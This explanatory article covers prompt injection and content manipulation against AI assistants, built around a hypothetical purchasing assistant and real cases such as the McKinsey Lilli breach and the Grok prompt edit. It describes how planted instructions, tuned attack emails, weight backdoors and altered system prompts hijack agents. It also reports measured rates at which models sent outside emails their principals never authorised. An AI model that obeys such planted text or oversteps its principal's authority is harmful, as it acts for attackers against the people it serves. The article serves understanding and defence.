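# Prompt Injection and Content Manipulation: How Write Access to AI Systems Corrupts Their Outputs and Decisions

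## What an AI system reads, and who can write to it

Prompt injection is an attack on software built around a large language model, a program trained on vast amounts of text to produce new text in response to the text it receives. The attacker puts instructions into something the model will read, such as an email or a web page, and the model follows them even though the attacker has no authority to instruct it. In a related attack, content manipulation, the attacker changes or adds material that the model uses as evidence, such as a price list or a product review. This material may contain no instructions.

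Prompt injection and content manipulation both depend on write access, meaning the ability to add or change text that an AI system will later read. A database administrator has it, and so does a stranger who knows a company's email address, if a model reads the inbox. Public chatbots are the familiar targets, but the UK government's guidance on prompt risks, *AI Insights* (updated March 2026), warns that internal systems are also vulnerable if they communicate with a model for almost any reason.

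### How an application assembles a context

When a model answers, it relies only on what it learned in training and the text in its context. Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, defines context in *Effective context engineering for AI agents* as the set of tokens (words and pieces of words) that go into the model when it generates a reply. Anthropic's *The new rules of context engineering for Claude 5 generation models* (2026) describes the user's prompt as "only a small part of the context", and much of the rest as coming from standing instructions, project files, stored memories and guides that the model can open when it needs them.

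Buyers at Brackwell, a hypothetical furniture manufacturer, use a purchasing assistant to choose suppliers. One buyer asks it which supplier Brackwell should use for 40,000 cabinet hinges this spring. Before the model responds, the software around it starts assembling a context.

The system prompt contains the standing instructions of the operator (whoever runs the application, here Brackwell), and the software places it ahead of every conversation. Brackwell's system prompt requires the assistant to compare at least three suppliers and to reject any that lacks a current safety certificate. The buyer never sees it. System prompts can be long, but Anthropic cut more than 80% of the one in Claude Code, its programming assistant, for its newest models and measured no loss on its coding evaluations. It moved some of the cut text into separate files that the model loads when a task needs them,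 so someone who inspected only the system prompt would miss part of what steers the answer.

Documents come after the system prompt and the buyer's question. Brackwell keeps a store of supplier catalogues, certificates, old contracts and delivery records. The software searches the store for passages about hinges and copies them into the context, a method known as retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG. In *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a taxonomy of attacks from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025) note that the method is attractive because a company can change the information available to the model without retraining it. Brackwell adds a new price list on Monday and the assistant quotes from it on Tuesday. Anyone else who can get a document into the store can change that information in the same way.

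Another part of the context comes from memory. An assistant with memory saves notes outside the context, and the software loads them into later conversations. Brackwell's assistant might have a note, saved when a buyer complained last year, that one hinge maker tends to deliver late in December. Chu (2026), in *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents*, also counts the active conversation as memory, but only entries that outlast a conversation can affect the next one. People used to decide what to save. In Claude Code, for example, users once pressed a key to save something, but the software now saves whatever seems relevant to the work or the user, so the model helps write its own future context.

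The rest of the context concerns tools, which are functions that the surrounding software runs when the model calls them, such as searching the inbox or drafting an order. The context includes a description of each tool, so that the model can choose among them, and the result of each tool call. If the assistant searches the inbox for hinge quotations, the text of those emails enters the context. Chu observes that software typically adds tool results without explicitly marking how far to trust them. A supplier's sales pitch and Brackwell's purchasing policy then appear in the same text, and the model has no separate channel for instructions, which is a large part of why planted text can work.

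### Agents, and where the output goes

The purchasing assistant is an agent, a language model that acts through tools. Anthropic describes the usual arrangement as "LLMs autonomously using tools in a loop". A simple chatbot assembles its context, answers and stops, whereas the assistant adds every tool result to its context, and each result affects what it does next. For example, it searches the inbox and finds four quotations. One of them mentions a certificate, so it looks for the certificate in the document store and, when it can't find it there, checks the supplier's website.

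Two things make it hard to track who wrote the text in an agent's context. First, nobody can list that text in advance, because the agent picks up much of it as it works. Anthropic reports that developers increasingly give agents file paths, stored queries and web links instead of the documents themselves, and let the agent open them as needed. Second, the text may be rewritten along the way. When a long task is about to overflow the context, the software has the model summarise the history and continues from the summary. An agent can also hand part of the job to a sub-agent, a second model with its own context, which may work through tens of thousands of tokens and often returns a summary of only 1,000 to 2,000. A sentence from a supplier's brochure can therefore end up in the model's own words, with no sign that a supplier wrote it.

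At Brackwell, some of the assistant's output goes to people. The buyer gets a recommendation, and suppliers get emails that the assistant has drafted. Some output goes to other programs. In the scoring step, the model gives each supplier a score from 0 to 100, and a program with no language model in it drafts an order to the supplier with the highest score. A chain like this, in which a model's output determines or shapes a decision, is called a decision pipeline. Output can also go to another agent, such as one belonging to the haulage firm that will collect the hinges, and become part of that agent's context.

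People are more likely to notice a mistake at some of these destinations than at others. A buyer can question a strange recommendation, but the ordering program receives only a number. Vassilev and colleagues point out that applications may build a command from a model's output and execute it without human supervision, so an attacker who can shape the output can cause harm in later steps.

### Integrity, and how it differs from secrecy

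*Data Integrity*, a NIST guide for businesses (Cawthra, Ekstrom and colleagues, 2020), lists the three traditional aims of information security. Confidentiality means keeping information from people who have no right to see it. Availability means that people who need information can get it reliably and in time. Integrity means guarding information against improper modification or destruction.

Protecting data from theft does not necessarily protect it from alteration. If someone copies the four hinge quotations and sells them to a competitor, that is a damaging breach of confidentiality, but the prices are still right and the assistant still recommends the right supplier. If someone changes a single digit in one quotation, Brackwell may buy from the wrong firm, even though no secret has leaked and every system is running. Encrypting the inbox would not stop a false statement that arrives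 in a properly delivered email.

The categories overlap in places. Cawthra and colleagues count ransomware, which scrambles a victim's files, as an attack on integrity, although the victim first notices that the files are unavailable. They also count insertion and deletion alongside modification, which matters for AI systems because adding a document to a store is often easier than editing one already there. Their examples include attackers who change payroll information to their own benefit, so that the payroll software works correctly but pays out the wrong money.

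NIST's glossary lists more than twenty definitions of *integrity*. One of the most useful describes data that people have modified "only in a specified and authorized manner", which limits both who may change the data and how. A Brackwell clerk may be allowed to update a supplier's address but not its safety rating.

For AI systems, however, checking that each stored item is intact is not enough. A supplier might send Brackwell an email containing text that leads the assistant to mark down a rival. The supplier was allowed to send the email, and the mail server kept it exactly as it arrived, so any check for tampering would pass it. But the supplier had no right to change the rival's score. Vassilev and colleagues define an integrity violation to cover this kind of case, in which an attacker forces a system to misperform against its intended objectives and produce output that suits the attacker.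 Both senses of integrity are needed, because a record in the document store can be altered, and a score can also be corrupted when nobody has tampered with the data.

Chu divides an AI agent into seven layers, from the underlying model to the governance around it, and names integrity as the main target of attacks at every layer. Chu's reason is that agents cause harm by acting contrary to what the user intended. This is one researcher's classification, not a count of incidents, and many known attacks on assistants aim to steal data. But the reasoning is sound for systems like Brackwell's, which exist to recommend and act.

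### Two forms of write access

Privileged write access comes from control over a system, such as an administrator's password, the right to change code in a repository, or an account on the database that holds the assistant's instructions. An insider may already have such access, but an outsider has to steal it or find a flaw that grants it, as security researchers did with an internal chatbot at the consultancy McKinsey.

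Ordinary write access requires no control over anything that belongs to Brackwell. People have it because the company wants to hear from them, or because the assistant reads the open web. They can email a quotation, post a review of a hinge or publish a page that the assistant will find. Chu similarly describes an "external" attacker as someone without system access who can still place content where the agent will come across it.

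Vassilev and colleagues use the term "resource control" for the ability to modify documents, web pages and other material that a model takes in while running. They distinguish it from "query access", the ability to put questions to the model directly. The distinction is helpful because a supplier who emails Brackwell never talks to the assistant. But resource control covers both a stolen database password and a published web page. That difference matters a lot when a company is deciding what to protect, because it can revoke a password but can hardly stop suppliers from writing to it.

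Write access also differs from authority. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec*, which explains the rules for OpenAI's own models, lists OpenAI, developers and users among the sources of instructions and gives each instruction an authority level for resolving conflicts. Chu gives a similar ranking, with the developer first, then the operator, the user and finally the environment, which includes emails and web pages. Under this ranking, a supplier has no authority to direct Brackwell's assistant, however many emails the supplier sends. Instructions from legitimate sources can also conflict. When Anthropic staff read transcripts of their own work with Claude Code, they found requests that contained directions both to leave documentation as appropriate and to add no comments. These conflicts arose without an attacker, because several people had written parts of one context without seeing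 the whole.

The table applies this to the purchasing assistant, assuming a fairly typical set-up in which suppliers can upload their own certificates and brochures.

| Part of the assistant | Who has privileged write access | Who has ordinary write access | What a change there could affect |
|---|---|---|---|
| System prompt | Brackwell's developers, and anyone who controls the database or repository that holds it | Nobody, if access controls work | Every answer to every buyer |
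| Supplier document store | Purchasing staff and administrators | Suppliers, through the files they upload | Any answer for which the search picks out the changed or added document |
| Memory | Administrators of the storage | Buyers, through their conversations; indirectly, the author of anything the assistant makes a note of | Later conversations, including ones on other subjects |
| Inbox | Mail administrators, and anyone with a staff member's password | Anyone who has the address | The quotations the assistant compares and the replies it drafts |
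| Scoring step | The developers who maintain the scoring rule | Nobody can edit the rule, but suppliers write much of the text that the model scores | The ranking of suppliers, and so the draft order |

The rows are connected because the assistant can read an email, save a note about it in memory and use that note a month later when it scores a bid. Someone who can only write to the inbox may therefore influence parts of the system that outsiders can't access directly. Scoring is the clearest example, because even if Brackwell completely locked the formula, the scores would still depend on what suppliers say about themselves. Human purchasing departments also rely on suppliers' claims, which can be exaggerated, but the assistant may treat a supplier's text as an instruction rather than just a claim, and a program may act on the result before anyone has read it.

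The changes in the table all leave the model itself intact, so it would answer properly again if it received clean text. Altering the training data or the weights (the tables of numbers that training produces) changes the model itself, and the change remains wherever that model is used. Pogorelec (2026), in *Microsoft researchers demonstrate hidden backdoor technique for AI agents*, describes a November example in which researchers edited fewer than ten rarely active neurons so that an agent would run an attacker's command when a trigger appeared. The method requires write access to the stored weights, and Microsoft has not seen attackers use it.

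## Why language models can mistake data for instructions

A supplier may be able to mislead Brackwell's assistant with one sentence in an email telling it to rank that supplier first, whereas planting a backdoor in a model's weights requires an intruder.

### A question of authority

Prompt injection happens when a model acts on an instruction in text it reads, even though the instruction's author had no right to give it. If the assistant reads the supplier's sentence but ignores it, the supplier has only attempted an injection.

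Authority always applies to a particular decision. A hinge supplier may set its own prices and delivery dates, but it may not decide how Brackwell ranks competing suppliers. *Beyond Instruction Override* (2026), a benchmark of attacks on agents, makes the same distinction. It counts a case as indirect prompt injection if three conditions hold. The attacker controls content that the agent meets during an ordinary task. The user's request, or a record it names, settles the decision at stake. Accepting the planted content would produce a different and harmful result.

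Whether a sentence is phrased as a command is a poor guide to whether it has authority over the assistant. If a brochure tells customers to order in boxes of 500, the assistant should follow that instruction when it works out quantities, because the buyer wants an order that the supplier can fill. *On Task, Off Track* (2026) holds that outside content may offer information and even guidance for the task, but cannot by itself authorise a departure from what the user and the operator asked for.

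Simon Willison (2024), the programmer who named prompt injection, complained that people kept using the term when they meant jailbreaking, which is getting a model to produce something its maker trained it to refuse, such as instructions for making a weapon. *Prompt Injection versus Jailbreaking Definitions* reproduces Willison's definitions, in which prompt injection is an attack on applications that combine untrusted text with a developer's trusted prompt. Jailbreaking targets the model's own safety filters and doesn't require combining the two.

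Prompt injection and jailbreaking can be hard to distinguish when a user tries to overrule an operator. *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (2026) discusses a logged-in customer who tells a service agent to ignore its instructions and explain the company's secret pricing algorithm. The customer is allowed to talk to the agent but not to override the operator's instructions, so this is direct prompt injection. In indirect prompt injection, the instruction arrives in content such as an email or a web page. If the same customer persuaded the agent to give a recipe for poison, that would be a jailbreak, even if the operator had no rule about poison.

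An honest model error involves no planted instruction. The assistant might misread a price, or do more than anyone with authority asked. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian (2026), in *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections*, tested for such overreach with 100 email threads. In each, a colleague asked an assistant to do something its principal had authorised and also to email an outside contact, which the principal had not authorised. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 sent the outside email in 65% of the threads, GPT-5.4 in 34% and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 6%. When the principal added that external emails needed sign-off, GPT-5.4 and Claude stopped sending them, while GPT-5.2 still sent them in 12% of threads. It makes sense to call these results errors because nobody was trying to deceive the assistant, but they are very close to injection because a request took effect beyond its author's authority.

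### How the attack got its name

In September 2022, Riley Goodside published experiments with GPT-3, an OpenAI model that developers were already building into software. Goodside asked the model to translate an English text into French. The text contained an instruction to disregard the request and output a taunt, and the model output the taunt. It did so again after Goodside added a warning that the text might contain tricks.

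A day later, Willison (2022) named the attack in *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3* and argued that it was a security flaw, because developers built applications by joining their own instructions to whatever a user typed. That same week, a recruitment start-up released a Twitter bot that used GPT-3 to answer any mention of remote work, and people soon got it to talk about overthrowing the president. Four days after naming the attack, Willison (2022), in *I don't know how to solve prompt injection*, was more worried than amused because he had found no reliable defence.

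In these early cases, the attacker typed the instruction directly into the application. Greshake, Abdelnabi and colleagues (2023) showed that an attacker could also hijack a model indirectly, through instructions in retrieved documents, web pages or tool results. Their finding matters more for a company like Brackwell, whose assistant has few users but reads text that anyone can write.

### One sequence of tokens

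Before the model processes a context, the software joins all the parts into one sequence of tokens. Special markers show where each part begins and what role it has, such as system prompt, user's message or tool result. The model then uses a table to replace each token with a list of numbers, called an embedding. It uses the same table for every part, so the word "order" starts with the same numbers in Brackwell's purchasing policy as in a supplier's email. *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models* (Pant, Lohani and Kumar, 2026) compares a collection of system prompts with 50,000 user messages and reports that between 61.5% and 82.3% of the distinct tokens in the prompts, depending on the model family, also appeared in the messages.

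The embeddings then pass through a stack of layers, where a mechanism called attention lets each position use information from the ones before it. After the last layer, the model predicts the next token. The tokens of the supplier's email can affect that prediction only through the same layers as those of the purchasing policy, because the model has no separate input for commands.

The role markers are also tokens in the sequence. Developers train models to prioritize the system prompt over user messages and user messages over tool results, and the model learns to associate each marker with a degree of authority. But the marker is only one of the cues that affect how much authority the model gives a piece of text.

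Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, measured how those cues compete. They wrapped identical passages of web text in different role markers and trained a simple classifier, called a probe, to identify each passage's marker from the model's internal numbers. Because the passages were identical, the probe could learn only the effect of the markers. The researchers then relabelled the users' messages in 200 real conversations as tool results and applied the probe. If the markers governed how the model represents text, the probe should have classified the messages as tool output. It still gave a 76 to 88% probability that they came from a user, across four open models with roughly 20 to 120 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model).

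This seems to affect behaviour. In 1,000 attempts to make an agent leak a file, the attack worked 2% of the time when the planted command registered least strongly as the user's, and 70% when it registered most strongly. The later a piece of text comes, the less it registers as part of the system prompt, even with extra system markers inserted. This may explain why long system prompts become less effective.

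### SQL injection and the confused deputy

Willison took the name "prompt injection" from SQL injection. Programs use SQL to query databases, and a carelessly written program builds each query by pasting whatever a visitor typed, such as a username, into a command. A visitor who types SQL instead of a username can make the database run it. Parameterised queries prevent this by sending the command with a placeholder and the username separately, so the database treats the username as a value even if it looks like a command.

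In 2022 Willison hoped for something similar for language models, with one input for instructions and another for data. One OpenAI model already had separate fields for the two, but people could still inject instructions through the data field. By April 2023 Willison had added a note calling the idea "extremely difficult, if not impossible" on current architectures.

In December 2025, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre went further. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, by David C, its technical director for platforms research, argued that the comparison is dangerous because security staff who have dealt with SQL injection may assume that prompt injection has a similar cure. A database engine handles commands and values differently, so a developer can enforce the difference. A language model only predicts the next token from the text so far. For example, if a recruiter's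 system asks a model to score CVs, a candidate can hide text in a CV telling the model to approve it, and the recruiter has no way to pass the CV to the model strictly as data. Detecting attacks, training models to prioritise instructions over data and highlighting the data all try to add a distinction that the technology lacks.

David C would rather treat the model as a confused deputy, a program that someone with fewer privileges tricks into using its privileges for them. A supplier who can't place an order in Brackwell's name could trick the assistant into placing one. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) describes indirect injection in these terms: content enters as data, the model reinterprets it as an instruction, and the resulting action carries the user's authority even though the attacker really initiated it.

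Programmers can fix an ordinary confused deputy, but David C calls language models "inherently confusable". He therefore advises reducing the likelihood of prompt injection and the damage it can do, and not using a language model where the remaining risk is intolerable. SQL injection is a discouraging precedent, since it peaked around 2010, after SQL had become a core part of many websites, and it took a decade of breaches before better defaults made it rare.

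The comparison with SQL injection explains the cause of prompt injection, which is that text from different sources is joined together, but it is misleading about the fix. Pant and colleagues prefer a comparison with buffer overflows, in which an attacker writes data into a computer's memory and gets the machine to run it as code. Engineers never found a single fix for buffer overflows, but they contained the problem over roughly three decades with a series of partial defences and with programming languages that rule it out.

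### What researchers found inside models

Although the markers are weak, two studies from 2026 suggest that models often have an internal record of which text is an instruction, and that the problem arises after they form that record.

In *Readable Before Actionable*, Yu, Xing and colleagues (2026) worked mainly with Qwen-2.5-7B, an open model with about 7 billion parameters, and repeated parts of the work on Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B. They wrote 1,440 prompts in which the same command, such as adding two numbers, was sometimes the user's request and sometimes part of a note that the user wanted summarised. They varied the quotation marks independently so that punctuation would not reveal which was which. A probe distinguished requests from notes with a score of 0.924 on Qwen and 0.918 on Llama, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. A classifier given only length, punctuation and similar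 surface features scored 0.508.

Yu and colleagues then used activation patching, which copies part of a model's internal state from one run into another, to see whether the output would change. They took 100 pairs of requests, one calling for a weather tool and one for a calculator, and copied only the component of the state along the instruction-or-data direction. At layers 8 to 16 this never changed the choice of tool, although the probe could already detect the role there. At layers 18 to 22 it changed the choice in 82 to 98% of cases. This shows that late layers are sensitive to this direction, but not that the model normally uses it, because the two runs also differed in which tool they needed.

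Tests on realistic attacks support that caution. On AgentDojo, a set of simulated office tasks with planted instructions, the same direction barely reduced the success of attacks sent through Slack messages. A different direction, estimated by comparing hijacked runs with runs that resisted, cut attack success from 34.6% to 21.2%. Directions learned from one source of text worked poorly on others. The edit did not protect Llama against attackers who adapted to it, and their success rate went from 26.3% to 27.4%.

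Wen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Where Do LLMs Decide to Break the Rules?*, found a similar gap between the layers where an attack can be detected in a model and the later layers that most affect whether it complies. They gave five open models, with 4 to 32 billion parameters, the role of a customer service agent and sent 300 queries, some of which told the model to abandon the role. Whenever a model complied, they reran it with its internal state at one layer replaced by the average state from runs that had resisted. In Qwen3-4B, their main model, a probe detected the attack with at least 80% accuracy at every layer, but replacing the state had little effect before layer 19 of 36 and the most effect at layer 24. Across the models they tested in this setting, replacing the state at the most effective layer reversed compliance in 77 to 92% of cases.

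Those figures are much lower outside the laboratory setting. On two public collections of more varied attacks, the reversal rate fell to about 12%, though it peaked at the same layer. When Qwen3-4B reasoned step by step before answering, the peak was 21%. In a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only some of its parameters for each token, it was 6%, compared with 4% for random noise. In agent tasks, replacing the state at a single token worked no better than noise at any layer. Developers now run their strongest models as agents that reason at length, so we can infer little about those systems from these numbers. The broader finding, that a model can register an attack and still comply, is more likely to apply to them.

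These results are in slight tension with those of Ye and colleagues, whose probes classified user-like text as the user's. The results probably differ because the user in Yu and colleagues' prompts said plainly what the command was for, and no text imitated another role. A model may keep track of roles well enough until someone writes text designed to sound like another role. Recognising that a prompt contains an attack, as the models of Wen and colleagues did, is a different skill from identifying who wrote each sentence.

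### The case against a complete fix inside the model

Many researchers doubt that training alone will ever stop models from mistaking data for instructions. They argue that both arrive through a single channel, and the model separates them only by what it has learned. Learned behaviour has exceptions, and attackers will search for them, so these researchers conclude that no model can be completely safe on its own.

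Today's products give the model instructions and data through a single channel, but designers could change this. ASIDE, a method that Zverev and colleagues proposed in 2025, gives instruction tokens and data tokens different embeddings from the first layer. *Semantic Overlays* (2026) marks data outside the tokens, so an attacker cannot imitate the mark by typing it. Pant and colleagues offer a proof that perfect prevention is impossible in ordinary models, but they exempt designs that enforce the separation between instructions and data, as well as systems in which software outside the model authorises each action.

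But a reliable mark only identifies where text came from, and the model still has to learn how to treat that text. In every attack that beat the defense in *Semantic Overlays*, the developer had told the model to treat the data as instructions, for example by following the steps in a document. The marked steps then carried the developer's authority, and the model followed them. When the developer had also forbidden an output that the steps would produce, the model was inconsistent, splitting four to two across six nearly identical versions of one test.

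It is hard to dispute that models learn to separate instructions from data. Wen and colleagues compared Qwen3-4B before and after the training that teaches it to follow instructions. It could distinguish attacks from ordinary questions perfectly both times, but it complied with 65% of attacks before the training and 28% after. A learned separation can still be strong. The training more than halved compliance in a small model, and if an internal signal already separates instructions from data, further training might make the model's behaviour follow that signal more closely. Ye and colleagues accept that the strongest models generally catch older attacks, but they attribute this to memorised patterns, which would leave the models vulnerable to new phrasings.

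The step from "learned" to "has exceptions" bears the most weight, and Pant and colleagues try to prove it. They define a property called semantic-faithful control. Take two pieces of untrusted text that mean the same thing but differ in wording or encoding, and place each after the same trusted instructions. The model's decisions about refusing, calling tools or writing to memory should then have the same probabilities in both cases. To guarantee this from inside, the model would need to know which text is untrusted. If trusted and untrusted text are equally common, the lowest possible error in telling them apart from their internal representations is

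error = ½ × (1 − TV)

where TV, the total variation distance, runs from 0 when the two kinds of representation are distributed identically to 1 when they never overlap. At a TV of 0.9, even an ideal judge would be wrong 5% of the time. Any defence inside the model must therefore rely on learned boundaries. The same content can take endlessly many forms, training covers a finite number of them, and so training cannot certify the rest.

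However, a model might handle every unseen form correctly even if no one can prove that it will. The last step of the proof moves from "cannot guarantee" to "fails" without showing why. The proof also establishes the overlap only for single tokens and assumes it for the richer representations in later layers. In the paper's own test, two small models refused all five injection techniques. *The Defense Trilemma* (2026) proves a narrower result about wrappers that rewrite dangerous prompts before the model sees them and leave safe ones alone. It treats prompts as points in a continuous space and shows that such a wrapper must pass at least one borderline prompt unchanged. The result does not cover changes to the model itself.

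Attackers do search for wording that works. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian set one model to write emails that would make an assistant send a message its user had not authorised. Emails not tuned for the attack worked 0.67% of the time against Claude Sonnet 4.6. The attacking model's first email worked in 61.4% of cases, and with up to 15 attempts in each of three runs, the model succeeded in 96.7% of scenarios. The attacking model had advantages that a supplier would lack, including the assistant's system prompt and feedback on each attempt. Real attackers may get one try and never learn why it failed, and repeated tries leave traces in a company's logs. These limits make successful attacks rarer, but an attacker can practise on a similar system first. The finished emails also worked against GPT-5.4 in 63.3% of cases, without further revision.

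Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian add an argument that does not depend on channels. Suppose an email claims that the department head has approved a refund, and the assistant cannot check. The assistant sees the same text whether the claim is true or false, so it must pay with the same probability in both cases. If it pays 30% of the time, it wrongly refuses 70% of honest requests and pays 30% of false ones. A human clerk would face the same trade-off. A signature or a call to the department head can remove it by verifying the claim. The researchers accept that their proof does not show that such indistinguishable pairs of true and false claims will always exist.

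Willison (2025), in *Dane Stuckey (OpenAI CISO) on prompt injection risks for ChatGPT Atlas*, reported that OpenAI's security chief called prompt injection an unsolved security problem after the company launched a browser with an agent in it. Google DeepMind wrote in May 2025, after hardening its Gemini models, that no model is completely immune and that its goal was to make attacks harder and costlier. The proofs so far do not show that the problem is unsolvable for every possible model, but they do give a company good reason not to rely on the model's judgement alone to protect a payment system.

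### Two hard cases

A web page about cabinet fittings includes a polite request that any AI system reading it cite the page. The publisher is entitled to make this harmless-sounding request, but as Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Who Is Your Agent Serving?*, permission to publish content does not bring authority to direct someone else's agent. If a buyer asks an assistant for sources and it uses the page, it should cite the page regardless of the request. If it cites the page only because of the request, the publisher has injected an instruction, though a trivial one. *Beyond Instruction Override* counts only harmful outcomes, so it would exclude this case. That is sensible for a benchmark, but a definition based on authority has to include the case, because a publisher who can obtain a citation this way might also obtain a recommendation.

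Suppose a buyer forwards an email from a colleague, Priya, and tells the assistant to do what she asks. Priya wants the new hinge drawings sent to a supplier. The assistant follows an instruction in an email, but this is not prompt injection, because the buyer authorized it to act on Priya's request. A filter that removed every instruction from every email would break the task. If someone had slipped a request to change the supplier's bank details into the same thread, though, carrying it out would be injection, since the buyer meant to delegate only to Priya, and only for ordinary work.

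If the buyer had asked only for a summary, sending the drawings would have exceeded the assistant's instructions, even if the buyer was pleased afterwards. Models are bad at recognising which actions the user has authorised. When Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian gave Llama-3.3-70B emails that invited a reply, it correctly replied in over 97% of cases where the user had authorised replies, but it also replied in about half of the cases where the user had asked only for a summary. A version with extra training against prompt injection did worse, replying in 85 to 88% of the summary-only cases.

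## Changing the system prompt and configuration

Someone who can edit Brackwell's system prompt can manipulate the assistant without it making a mistake, whereas a supplier who plants an instruction in an email needs the assistant to give that email too much authority. Suppose an intruder adds a line telling the assistant to prefer one hinge maker whenever that firm's price is within 10% of the lowest. The line appears among Brackwell's purchasing rules, which the assistant is supposed to follow, so it complies.

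Training a model to ignore untrusted text does not protect against this attack. The better a model has learned to prioritize the system prompt over emails and web pages, the more faithfully it will follow the intruder's line. The wording is no evidence of tampering either, because Brackwell might have written the same line after negotiating a discount, and the assistant would have received the same tokens. A model may refuse an instruction that is plainly harmful whoever gives it, such as one to erase a customer's files, but an instruction to prefer one supplier looks like ordinary business.

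### Whether an altered system prompt is prompt injection

If prompt injection is defined by authority, the added line counts as prompt injection once the assistant acts on it, because the intruder has no authority over Brackwell's purchasing. Willison's definition is narrower because it assumes that the developer's prompt can be trusted, which isn't true here. The remedy is the same under either definition. Brackwell has to control who can write to the prompt, since the problem is in the prompt and not in the model's training.

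Some changes fall outside both definitions. If the intruder deletes the rule about safety certificates, the assistant will start recommending uncertified suppliers, although nobody has given it a new instruction. The intruder could also change the configuration, the settings that determine which model answers, which documents it can search and which tools it can use. These changes violate integrity and can do as much harm as an added instruction.

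An insider's authority depends on procedure as well as job title. A Brackwell developer might be allowed to edit the system prompt only after a colleague approves the change. A developer who skips that step has write access but no authority to make the change. But if Brackwell's managers order a slanted instruction and follow their own procedure, the instruction is the operator's decision and not an injection, even if it is bad for buyers.

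### The McKinsey case

In 2023 the consultancy McKinsey launched Lilli, an internal assistant that searches the firm's research and helps consultants with client work. More than 70% of McKinsey's roughly 43,000 staff had adopted Lilli, and they sent it over 500,000 prompts a month. On 28 February 2026, an AI agent run by the security firm CodeWall broke into the system. According to CodeWall's *How We Hacked McKinsey's AI Platform*, the agent started without a password or inside knowledge and had full read and write access to the live database within two hours. Paul Price, CodeWall's founder, told the technology news site The Stack that the attack used $20 of tokens.

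Parts of Lilli's interface accepted requests without a login, and one of them was open to SQL injection, an old and familiar attack that gave prompt injection its name. Price said that McKinsey's own tools and outside testers had missed the flaw for more than two years. D'Angelo argues in *McKinsey's Lilli Looks More Like an API Security Failure* that AI had little to do with how the agent got in but greatly affected how far the damage could have spread. If a company keeps its assistant's instructions as ordinary rows in a database, anyone who can write to the database can change how the assistant behaves without having to trick the model.

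CodeWall reported reaching 46.5 million chat messages, 57,000 user accounts and 3.68 million passages from the documents that Lilli searches. It also reached 95 configurations, across 12 types of model, which it said revealed Lilli's system prompts and the limits on what it would do. CodeWall inferred that an attacker could have silently rewritten the prompts. The attacker might have skewed the financial advice that consultants received, or got Lilli to include confidential information in text that they would paste into client documents. Removing a rule from the prompts could also have made Lilli more vulnerable to ordinary prompt injection, by making it more willing to obey instructions in the documents it read.

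There is no report that anyone rewrote a prompt. CodeWall says it did only what it needed to confirm the flaws and their extent, and it describes no test in which it changed an instruction. Some later accounts are less precise. Jon Iwry, in Wharton's *Two Early 2026 AI Exposures* (2026), describes 95 system prompts that were all "fully writeable", but CodeWall counted 95 configurations and claimed separately that the prompts were in a database it could write to. CodeWall's only claim about the document passages was that anyone could have read them.

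CodeWall alerted McKinsey on 1 March. By the next day McKinsey had closed the unprotected parts of the interface and taken its development environment offline. CodeWall published its account on 9 March. McKinsey confirmed the vulnerability and said it had fixed it within hours. It also said that an investigation, supported by an outside forensics firm, had found no evidence that CodeWall or anyone else without authorisation had accessed client data or confidential client information. McKinsey's statement doesn't address whether anyone had altered Lilli's instructions while the flaw was open, which would also matter to consultants who had relied on its answers. Iwry recommends that companies check for such changes after a breach and consider whether they need to recheck the assistant's earlier answers.

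The two sides also disagree about whether files were exposed. CodeWall's account lists 728,000 files and mentions "a direct download URL for anyone who knew where to look". The Financial Times, in *McKinsey rushes to fix AI system after hacker exposes flaws*, described this as a list of file names. A person close to McKinsey told the newspaper that the files were in separate storage and "never at risk". CodeWall said its agent had automatically stopped trying to access files once it discovered the problems. The public evidence therefore indicates that file names, which can themselves be sensitive, were exposed, but it doesn't show that anyone could open the files.

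CodeWall published no screenshots or database queries, so outsiders can't check its totals. *CodeWall says it hacked McKinsey's AI platform*, a security writer's commentary on the case, points out that the figures might be either records the agent retrieved or just row counts. It separates what the agent could have reached, what it opened and what it copied out. CodeWall mostly describes what the agent could have reached, and McKinsey's statement describes what it opened, so both could be telling the truth. The writer also doubts that nine days were enough to establish whether anyone else had used the flaw earlier, and asks whether McKinsey's policy for outside security researchers covered Lilli's live system, though Price regards the policy as permission.

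CodeWall had a reason to make the breach sound dramatic, because it sells the kind of testing that found the flaw. Price told the Financial Times that he was its only employee. But McKinsey confirmed a vulnerability, and Price says that McKinsey staff proofread and amended his account before agreeing on a publication date. If so, they had a chance to object to the claim of write access. That makes the claim fairly credible, but it's still unclear how many of the 95 configurations an attacker could have changed.

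### Whether a changed prompt leaves a trace

CodeWall also claimed that a modified prompt, unlike a compromised server, "leaves no log trail". This is plausible for a carelessly run system. Developers normally change code through a repository that records the author, the time and the previous version, but someone can overwrite a database row without creating any such record.

But if Brackwell's administrators turn on auditing for the table that holds the system prompt, the database will record when each change was made and by which account. The commentary on CodeWall makes this objection, adding that saved versions of the configuration or monitoring for unusual activity might also reveal tampering. However, an attacker who gets in through a flaw in the application usually acts under the application's own database account, so the log may show that the prompt changed at 2 a.m. but not who changed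 it.

CodeWall's claim is also hard to reconcile with McKinsey's forensic finding. If investigators had records detailed enough to detect access to client data, they would probably also have had some record of a changed prompt. If they had few records, we can conclude little from their failure to find evidence. It isn't clear from the public statements how detailed the records were.

### Changes to Grok's instructions

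In February 2025, a line appeared in the system prompt of Grok, a chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, telling it to disregard sources that said Musk or Donald Trump spread misinformation. *xAI chief engineer blames former OpenAI employee after Grok blocks results* (Nolan, 2025) reported that co-founder Igor Babuschkin said an employee had added the line without asking anyone for confirmation, believing it would help. Babuschkin said that Musk was not involved and that xAI removed the line as soon as people pointed it out. xAI's reviewers had missed the change, according to eWeek.

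Users discovered the line because xAI let them see Grok's system prompt. They would have found it much harder to detect from the answers, because an answer that leaves out a group of sources can still be fluent and well referenced. Babuschkin argued that the episode showed the value of keeping prompts open. This is fair, but it also means xAI depended on its users to catch something its own reviewers had approved or overlooked.

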